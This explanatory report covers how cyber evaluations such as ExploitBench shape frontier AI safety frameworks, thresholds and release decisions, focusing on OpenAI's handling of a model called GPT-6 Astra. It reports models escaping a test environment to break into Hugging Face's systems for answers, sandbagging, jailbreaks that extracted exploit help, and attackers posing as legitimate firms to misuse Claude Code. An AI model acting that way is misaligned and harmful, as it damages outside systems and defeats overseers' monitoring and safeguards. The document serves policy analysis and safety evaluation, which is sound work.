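# How cyber capability tests feed into the safety evaluation of frontier AI models

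## What cyber evaluations and safety frameworks are

Cyber evaluations test whether an AI model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and work its way through a computer network as an attacker would. AI developers run these tests on new models before release, and government institutes and private testing firms run others. The results feed into the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do if a model has them.

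OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can write working attacks on known browser flaws. The score alone cannot show whether the company should release the model, because that decision involves several other steps. The developer describes the attacks it is worried about (a threat model), sets in advance the level of ability that would call for stronger protection (a capability threshold), and picks a test that can stand in for the real attack (a proxy task). From the test result and other evidence, the developer formally decides whether the model has reached the threshold (a determination). This determination governs which safeguards the model needs. The developer then decides whether to release the model based on the residual risk, which is the danger that remains once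 the safeguards and outside defences are in place.

The frameworks that set out these steps are recent. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates OpenAI's first version to 18 December 2023 in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The later version that OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra includes cyber as a domain alongside biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry body, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had by February 2026 published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI announced a revision of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach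 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that another was in preparation.

### From a flaw to an exploit

When the maintainers of a web browser publish a fix for a flaw, anyone can read the fix and work out what was wrong, including people who want to attack users who have not yet updated. A disclosed flaw is called an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know of, so they have had zero days to fix it. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a flaw to do something the system should forbid, such as running an attacker's program on the computer of someone who only opened a web page.

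Turning a flaw into an exploit takes a lot of work. Lee and Brumley (2026) describe the process as a ladder in *ExploitBench*, a benchmark built from 41 disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. On the lowest rung, the attacker gets V8 to execute the faulty lines. On the next, the attacker makes it crash. A crash does not give the attacker control, so the attacker has to turn it into a way of reading and writing memory at will, first inside the region where V8 confines its own data and then outside it. On the top rung, the attacker runs their own code.

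V8 is a hardened target, meaning a system with current patches and several working layers of defence. One layer is the confined memory region. In another, the operating system shuffles the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot guess where anything is. Lee and Brumley left these defences switched on. A test that disables them is easier and measures a different ability.

Two other kinds of test are common. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a puzzle in which the model must recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. The Frontier Model Forum points to weaknesses in both. A CTF gives the model a precisely defined target, which a real intruder often lacks, and the model's training data may have included published solutions. A range is closer to a real network, but it may have no defenders.

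### Choosing what to test

A threat model describes an attacker, a target and the steps between them, and identifies the step that holds the attacker back. For the browser flaw, the attacker might be a criminal gang that wants to reach users before they update. The gang has servers and a way to lure people to a web page, but nobody who can write the exploit in time. An AI model removes this obstacle if it can write the exploit in hours, but not if it can only explain how browsers work.

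Developers start from harms much larger than those one gang causes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of the model, lists a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack takes.

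The developer then sets a threshold. In principle this could be a level of risk, such as a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, but nobody can estimate that reliably. It could also be the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Most firms use capability as a compromise, though the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is also hard to measure. In the browser example, the threshold might be the ability to write a working exploit for a newly disclosed flaw without expert help. OpenAI's top level, Critical, is far more demanding and requires a model to develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or carry out novel attacks from start to finish.

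Evaluators cannot responsibly test a model on real users' computers, so they use proxy tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes three approaches. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough, and to stop there if the new one is weaker. A bottleneck assessment tests the one skill that experts think holds attackers back, which here is exploit writing. A threat simulation covers a large part of the attack. For instance, evaluators may ask people to attempt it in a laboratory, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

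ExploitBench is closest to a bottleneck assessment. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the published fix and the usual debugging tools, and has to climb the ladder from there. OpenAI notes that the setup "is not a full Chrome renderer or production browser deployment". An attacker would still have to escape the restricted process in which Chrome runs each page and make the exploit reliable on other people's machines. The flaws are also N-days, meaning they are already publicly known. So even a perfect score could not show on its own that a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold.

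### Why a test result is normally a lower bound

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, token budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. If a model fails to write a browser exploit, testers have learned only that it failed with the prompt, tools and budget they used, and someone else may do better with the same model. Lee and Brumley saw this with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. In their own plain test setup, it stopped just short of using one V8 flaw to run code, but it succeeded when they ran it in OpenAI's command-line tool.

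*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, on ExploitBench with a budget of 2,000 turns per task, where a turn is one response from the model. In 92.7% of runs, the model stopped calling its tools before the budget ran out, as happens when a model outputs that the task is finished or that further progress is infeasible. On a subset of 21 flaws, it earned 32.4% of the available credit this way. Credit rose to 53.3% when the researchers answered every stop with a fixed request for more work and had the model summarise its progress whenever its working memory filled up.

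They also noticed that the summaries tended to repeat claims that some rung of the ladder was impossible to reach, even though later successes sometimes disproved them. When they instructed the model to record such claims as unproven, and restarted it from a fresh summary whenever stops became frequent, it reached 67.0% without any retraining. A tester who accepted the model's first stop would have reported less than half of what it could do.

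The 67.0% comes from one benchmark and includes credit for partial progress, so it does not mean working exploits for two thirds of the flaws. The gains also shrank as runs went on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other model in the experiment, gained about half as much from continuing past the first stop on the 20 harder flaws as on the 21 easier ones. Because the gains vary, a tester cannot recover a model's true ability by adding a fixed correction to its score.

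A model may also score low because its developer trained it to refuse such tasks, or because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI believes that contamination, the presence of old flaws and their solutions in the training data, may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench result. The same score can therefore understate what a model could do on the test with more effort and overstate what it would do with a flaw it has never seen.

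### From determination to release

Because a single result can overstate or understate a model's capability, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers base a determination on several evaluations and other sources of evidence. It admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. That leaves a lot to judgement, and a developer can act while still unsure, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It made the determination on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), after further benchmarks and expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system.

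A determination triggers safeguards. In the browser example, the developer might train the model to refuse to write the exploit, run a separate program that blocks the exploit if the model writes it anyway, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get it. The developer might also lift some restrictions for verified security staff, who need exploits to decide which flaws to fix first.

The risk that remains after safeguards is harder to determine than anything earlier in the process. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI estimates the likelihood of severe harm with safeguards in place, and it may not deploy a model at the High level, one below Critical, until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a Critical model, the same condition applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The phrase is open to interpretation, and the people who apply it work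 for OpenAI. For Astra, an internal group called the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided.

A developer can also release a model but limit who can use some of its abilities. When OpenAI released Astra, it initially limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. The Astra benchmark results in OpenAI's September post reflect Daybreak Blue access. The default version is more restricted, so the 100% result does not show what every customer can now do.

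### Two activities called red-teaming

In security, a "red team" is a group that plays the attacker. In AI, the term covers two jobs. Capability red-teaming tests what a model can do as an attacker, usually with its safeguards off. Specialists might have it work on the browser flaw and see how far it gets. In safeguard red-teaming, the safeguards are on and testers try to get the forbidden exploit anyway, typically with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the model's refusals.

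For Astra, four private organizations tested the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and it then added protections against them. ExploitBench was also used here, to check whether a jailbroken model could still write exploits. The same benchmark can therefore appear in a system card as evidence about both capability and safeguards, and a high score is a bad sign only if the safeguards were supposed to prevent it.

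Neither capability tests nor safeguard tests measure risk on their own. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 requests for a browser exploit, the one that gets through is harmless when the model cannot write the exploit. When it can, an attacker with several accounts may just ask a few hundred times. A capability result, in turn, doesn't account for who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that is already partly built. An intelligence service with its own exploit writers gains some speed from the model, while a gang that lacked only the exploit becomes able to carry out the attack. Neither gains much from an exploit for a publicly known, already patched flaw (an N-day) if most users' browsers update themselves within a day.

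### Two routes to harm

Besides being misused by a person, a model can cause harm by acting without authorization, when no one has asked for an attack. A model stuck on an assigned task might use the same browser exploit to break into a machine that holds the answer. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain the solutions. CSIS notes that the two problems are independent, since a model that follows instructions can still be dangerous when someone misuses it, and one that acts without authorization may be too weak to do damage.

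Both routes depend on the same ability, so a single capability test bears on both. But an exploit-writing score doesn't show whether a model will attack unasked, which requires evidence about its conduct. Identity checks and account bans don't help when there is no malicious user, so the developer has to rely on training, on isolating the model from other networks, and on monitors that can stop it mid-task. A model can also act without authorization during training, before its release gives outside customers a chance to misuse it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore extends the company's concern to how it develops and tests models internally. That includes the capability tests themselves, in which testers give a model hacking tools and switch off its safeguards.

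## How company frameworks define cyber thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale. It can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which presumably means flaws useful in a real attack.

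Critical also has two alternative criteria. A model meets the first if, equipped with tools, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It meets the second if it can invent and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's High threshold covers models that significantly increase existing dangers, while Critical covers models that could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". A model that could break into thousands of small firms through ordinary flaws might therefore be High even if it could not compromise an up-to-date browser. At both levels, OpenAI wants to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

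Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union and covers much of the same ground as its Preparedness Framework. The newer document has three cyber tiers. Tier 1 covers help comparable to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods. Tier 2 reuses the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High threshold and adds that the attacker is a small organization that gains substantially from the model. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

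However, the two documents tie these abilities to different amounts of harm. The newer one covers risks including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a far higher minimum for harm. If the same ability can serve as the threshold in both documents, OpenAI probably did not calculate that threshold from either figure.

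### Where other developers draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum collected its member firms' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table sorts the main ones by attacker, target and what the model has to do. Firms revise their frameworks often, and the entry for Anthropic predates version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Developer and level | Attacker | Target | What the model must be able to do |
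|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Systems with undiscovered, high-value flaws | Give material help, beyond public tools, in finding new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | None named | None named | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | None named | None named | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
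| Meta, Cyber 1 | None named | A company-sized network with best-practice protection | Compromise it from start to finish, automatically |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | None named | Popular, well-secured software | Find critical zero-days and exploit them reliably before defenders can patch them |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
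| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or expert and well-resourced | Major flaws for the unskilled attacker, hardened targets for the expert | Help the unskilled attacker find and exploit the flaws, or enable the expert to carry out novel strategies |
| OpenAI, High | None named | Reasonably hardened targets, or any system with operationally relevant flaws | Remove bottlenecks by automating attacks, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws |
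| OpenAI, Critical | None named | Many hardened critical systems, or a hardened target | Produce zero-day exploits without human intervention, or run a novel attack from a broad goal |

Only Amazon and Microsoft specify who the attacker is. Under Amazon's wording, a model that saved an expert months of work would not meet the threshold unless it also helped someone of moderate skill.

Meta describes the target most concretely. Its example of best-practice protection is a network in which every machine has current patches and users need more than a password to log in, which a tester could build. Meta's third threshold covers widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which has little to do with breaking into systems. Google DeepMind's threshold is much harder to test directly because it depends on expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage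 it would do. Someone therefore has to estimate how many people would attack and how often they would succeed. The Frontier Model Forum lists Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability threshold, though it is close to a risk threshold.

The companies also differ on how autonomous a model must be to meet a threshold. A model that can guide an inexperienced person through a destructive attack, but needs that person at every step, could meet Microsoft's High threshold but would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. Companies can therefore classify a model differently based on the same test results.

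The Frontier Model Forum describes only in general terms what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Firms carry out further assessments, add safeguards, or restrict development or deployment. In frameworks with several tiers, the lower tiers trigger precautions well before the risk becomes intolerable.

Despite these differences, the Forum sees an emerging consensus on two dangers. One is a model that enables people with little security training to carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is a model that can run a whole attack by itself, because attackers could then hit more targets at once without being limited by the number and working hours of skilled people. Nearly every member also treats the ability to discover zero-days as a major step up.

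The consensus is looser than this suggests. For instance, neither of OpenAI's levels mentions untrained people. The Forum also acknowledges that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, although these could do the most damage. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it includes expert attackers.

The firms also have not settled how to add up small gains across many users. If a model makes ten thousand novices slightly better at hacking, defenders may be unable to cope. It is unclear whether such a model should count as more or less dangerous than one that helps a single group carry out an enormous attack.

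### The words that need judgement

OpenAI placed Astra at Critical after expert tests on one fully patched browser and one fully patched operating system, along with benchmarks. Two systems may not count as "many", and a browser may not be a "critical" one. OpenAI evidently took success on a few difficult targets as a sign of a more general ability, which is reasonable because much of the skill carries over from one program to another. A stricter reader could still have asked for results on industrial controllers or banking systems.

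"Hardened" has a similar problem, because OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for its High threshold and "hardened" for Critical without defining the difference. A network with good passwords and one unpatched server might count as "reasonably hardened" or as neither. The Frontier Model Forum finds limited agreement on best practice in security and suggests that firms work out a common meaning for "state of the art" protection.

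"Novel" is even harder to test for, because a novel strategy can consist of familiar techniques in an unfamiliar order. An automated test usually checks only whether the model got in, so an expert has to read through what the model did to decide whether anyone had attacked that way before. Other frameworks use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Forum concedes that these leave developers to judge how much help is too much.

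A benchmark cannot settle whether a model has reached a threshold, because it has a fixed list of tasks and the thresholds are about systems in the wider world. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in a single program, so even a perfect score is little evidence of whether a model can exploit "many" systems. OpenAI says in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass does not establish that it has. If a model can't solve an easy exploitation task, it presumably can't do the much harder things that Critical describes. However, ruling out a threshold this way is only as reliable as the elicitation.

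The Frontier Model Forum suggests looking at several abilities together: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. It suggests that testers check whether the model does these things significantly better than other available resources. This gives reviewers more to go on, but the result again depends on how they interpret "significantly".

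A threshold that describes what attackers could do with a model still makes sense when the tests change, whereas one defined as 80% on a particular benchmark would become useless once models had trained on the answers. The drawback is that people who want to release the model get to interpret the description. OpenAI partly addresses this by leaning towards caution, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This helps when the evidence is incomplete, but less so when the evidence is clear and the dispute is about what a word like "many" means in the threshold.

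### How OpenAI gets from a score to a decision

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to major agent systems that only its own staff use. OpenAI may have to reassess an existing model if conditions change, for example if it lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes the weights.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, which is a score that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best tools available, to get close to what a determined attacker could extract. If the model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to use a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability.

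The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive, which might involve expert red-teaming or a study by outside evaluators. If the model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may stop there. A weak test setup could therefore end the inquiry too early. Kang and colleagues' experiments showed how much such a setup can understate a model's abilities.

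If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, OpenAI lists each way the deployed model could cause severe harm, the protections against that harm, and the evidence that they work. OpenAI also estimates the remaining risk and notes weaknesses in the evidence. To argue that malicious users are not a danger, the company might claim that they cannot get the model to help, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To argue that the model itself is not a danger, it might claim that the model reliably follows instructions or lacks the access it would need to do harm.

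OpenAI once tested safeguards by rerunning the capability evaluations with the safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach flawed, probably because a model can refuse every question in a benchmark and still help someone who has found a jailbreak.

The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI gives figures for how large a severe harm is but no numerical limit on how likely one may be, so a reader cannot tell whether a one-in-a-hundred chance per year would be acceptable or only a one-in-a-million chance.

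The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and appoints the group's members for one year at a time. The board of directors is the main check on leadership and can reverse its decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when they are available and it thinks a deployment warrants them, but they have no vote.

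*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 edition, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and expresses moderate concern about its thresholds, especially for cyber. It also criticizes the framework for including very little about the evaluations themselves. This last criticism seems right, because the framework requires indicative thresholds but does not state them. An outsider with a benchmark score therefore has to look in the system card to learn how OpenAI interpreted it.

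### Why Critical applies during development

Many of the dangers at the High level come from customers, who cannot misuse a model before they have access to it. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misuse by the time it releases the model. A Critical model could do serious damage before release, because someone could steal it or it could attack other systems during training. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. The company wants safeguards that hold up against malicious people inside and outside the company, and against the model itself.

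The difference in timing is not absolute, because a High model already needs security controls while OpenAI develops it. Before large-scale use inside the company, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, which means behavior that its developer and users do not want. OpenAI worries that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to work for long periods without direction might get past the isolation and monitoring that the company uses to manage every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category in which the High level triggers safeguards against misalignment.

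The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed that waiting until a model reached Critical was too late for some of the other protections. OpenAI had not designated any of the models involved as Critical. The first model it gave that designation was Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. In August, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring whenever it used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train or evaluate a model with tools. This requirement applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had assessed at High. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to all use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which may help explain why a company might not want to monitor every model.

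Under the framework's much stricter guideline for a Critical model, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the current edition in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

No newer edition appears to have come out before the Astra determination or in the months after it. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra in August, it let activities involving the model continue if they already met its stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

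On 1 September, OpenAI said the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out full attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. OpenAI set out these requirements in the same announcement in which it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Even if these requirements are read as the missing standard, outsiders had no chance to examine them before the company applied them.

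On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company treats safety cases as a distant goal and is working on a framework to codify the practice.

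According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model had to pass one safety review to move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before release. This is a substantial change from a procedure built mainly around deployment. The Safety Advisory Group's role is left rather open, since the description says only that the group "may" review these determinations.

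### Absolute and relative comparison

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it has certain abilities, whether or not other models already have them. To meet Amazon's threshold, a model has to provide help beyond what public research and tools offer. If a rival published an equally capable model, Amazon's next model might fall below Amazon's threshold even if it were no weaker than the last one.

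Comparing each new model with the best one already available can let danger grow in small steps. In an invented example, novices succeed in 5% of their attempts at some attack, and each new model raises that rate by a fifth. After five releases, they succeed about 12.4% of the time, two and a half times the original rate. No single release added much more than two percentage points, so a developer could have called each one a minor change. If two developers take turns, each can use the other's last release as the baseline.

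One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI does this for biological and chemical weapons, where it measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Against a fixed baseline, the fifth model in the example would show the whole increase. The cyber thresholds contain no such date. They have less need for one because they describe abilities in absolute terms, but the phrase "existing bottlenecks" in the definition of High may still set a moving baseline. As attackers adopt better tools, fewer bottlenecks remain for a new model to remove.

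Supporters of relative comparison reply that it measures what a release adds, which is what the developer has to decide about. If anyone can already download a model that writes the same exploits, withholding another one does little to stop attackers. It may also deprive defenders of a better tool for finding flaws, and the Frontier Model Forum expects firms to take such benefits into account. This argument is strongest when the existing model is freely downloadable, because nobody can take it back. It is weaker when the existing model is available only through a service with safeguards, because its abilities are not freely available to everyone.

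Both sides have a point. An absolute threshold shows when an ability has become dangerous enough to need protection, while a relative comparison shows how much difference one company's protection would make. The relative comparison becomes a problem when a developer uses it to avoid the absolute threshold and treats a dangerous ability as harmless because it is common.

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds in absolute terms but takes other developers' models into account when it decides on safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk those models already pose as part of its normal review. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, and judge that the change does not "meaningfully" increase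 the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying the least careful company, but they do not fully answer the argument about small steps. If a rival weakens its safeguards a little, OpenAI can weaken its own and remain the more protective of the two, and this can happen repeatedly. Each adjustment could pass as one that does not meaningfully increase the risk unless the Safety Advisory Group compares the latest safeguards with those in place before the first adjustment, which the framework does not require.

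## Evidence from real attacks and how it guides what to test

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold by removing bottlenecks for attackers, so testers need to know where those bottlenecks are. Records of real attacks can help because they show which steps took the most work and which ones attackers already hand to AI.

Google DeepMind has published a method for deriving tests from such records. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. Most of the examples it gives are modest, such as attackers seeking help with researching published flaws, adding encryption to malware, or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive.

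From these records and other databases of attacks, the researchers picked seven typical attack chains:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers

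They favoured attacks that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion is partly a forecast, so they did not choose based on the records alone.

The researchers then looked for the phases that cost attackers most. They used incident data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need without AI, and what else the attacker would have to pay for. The researchers converted the days into dollars and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

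| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Builds the exploit and the malware | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to break in | 9.8% |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% |

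With only 13 cases, one attack can move these averages a lot. Without SolarWinds, the share for the last phase drops to 11%.

Finally, the researchers chose 50 challenges aimed at the bottlenecks from a private collection owned by Pattern Labs, a testing firm, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental Google model, solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. The score of 11 out of 50 is now only of historical interest, because the model is old and had 30 commands per challenge, whereas Kang and colleagues allowed 2,000 turns on ExploitBench.

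### Why saving effort at a cheap phase changes little

The study gives no separate costs for each chain, so suppose that a malware attack takes 100 days of work, divided among the stages according to the averages in the table. Installation takes about 3 of those days. A model that does this stage instantly cuts the attack to 97 days, so an attacker with a fixed number of working days can run about 3% more attacks. A model that halves the work of weaponization saves 18 days, which allows about 22% more attacks.

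If a phase takes a share *s* of the attacker's total working time and a model makes that phase *k* times faster, the total falls by a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*), which can never exceed *s*. Even if weaponization took no time, the attacker would still need 64 days for the other phases.

This makes Gemini's results less worrying than they might look. It did best at evading detection and hiding who was responsible, succeeding 40% of the time. The researchers place these skills mainly in installation and command and control, which together make up less than 10% of the cost. Gemini succeeded only 6.25% of the time at exploiting flaws. The researchers still want testers to pay more attention to evasion, and they are probably right. Cost is a poor measure of evasion's value, because an attacker caught on day 90 may lose all 90 days of work.

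Cost shares are also misleading when an attacker lacks a skill altogether. The experts' estimates assume a trained professional, but a gang with no one who can write exploits, like the gang in the browser example, cannot get past weaponization by working longer.

The number of targets also matters because an attacker can reuse an exploit but has to study each new victim. Spread over 100 victims, 36 eight-hour days of weaponization come to about three hours each, while reconnaissance still takes 19 days per victim. A model that automates the work repeated for each victim could therefore greatly reduce the labor in a large campaign, even if it is not good at writing exploits.

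### The argument that ability tests miss the real risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, February 2025) argues that benchmark scores should not be treated as measurements of risk. A risk assessment has to establish what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark covers the first question and part of the second. How often attackers use a model also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them hit many targets at once, is easy to get and use, and gets past defences. The damage depends on who adopts the model, whether it enables a new kind of attack, and how many new attackers it brings in.

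Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, which writes fluent emails, had come out in November 2022. An industry group's count fell suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the end of a programme that gave away web domains. If so, phishing was limited by the supply of domains rather than the quality of the emails. They also cite an argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. In that case, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong thing.

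Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask, phrased innocently. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of them and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk moderate, because the answers only sped up known techniques for people who already understood them.

They discuss the objection that nobody can predict which abilities attackers will take up, so broad testing serves as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. This is a fair answer about where to focus research, but it works less well for a release decision, because a developer that waits for attackers to adopt an ability will act too late.

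Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected the risk to rise considerably if someone released open-source tools that automated parts of an attack. They also expected wider adoption once using AI agents no longer required building custom software around them. Both conditions had been met by the summer of 2026.

### From chat assistance to automated attacks

The misuse reports available to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, including OpenAI's from 2024, described attackers who used chatbots for debugging, basic scripting and research on avoiding detection. Google was still finding many of these uses in November 2025. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a China-linked attacker who got exploitation advice from Gemini by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag competition. An Iranian group posing as students accidentally gave Google the addresses of its control servers when it asked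 for help with its code.

That same month, Anthropic disclosed a much more automated operation. Attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They split the work into innocent-looking steps and, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* (2025), claimed to work for a legitimate security firm. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes invented passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025).

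Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese government. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* notes that no independent agency had confirmed this, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, praised the disclosure but asked how Anthropic had identified the attackers.

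Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* describes one in which a group targeting Ukrainian officials built a system that detected when security software had flagged the group's malware and rewrote the code until it got past the software. Anthropic found the group's methods consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which the US government ties to Russian foreign intelligence. The similarity suggests a link, but another group could have copied the methods.

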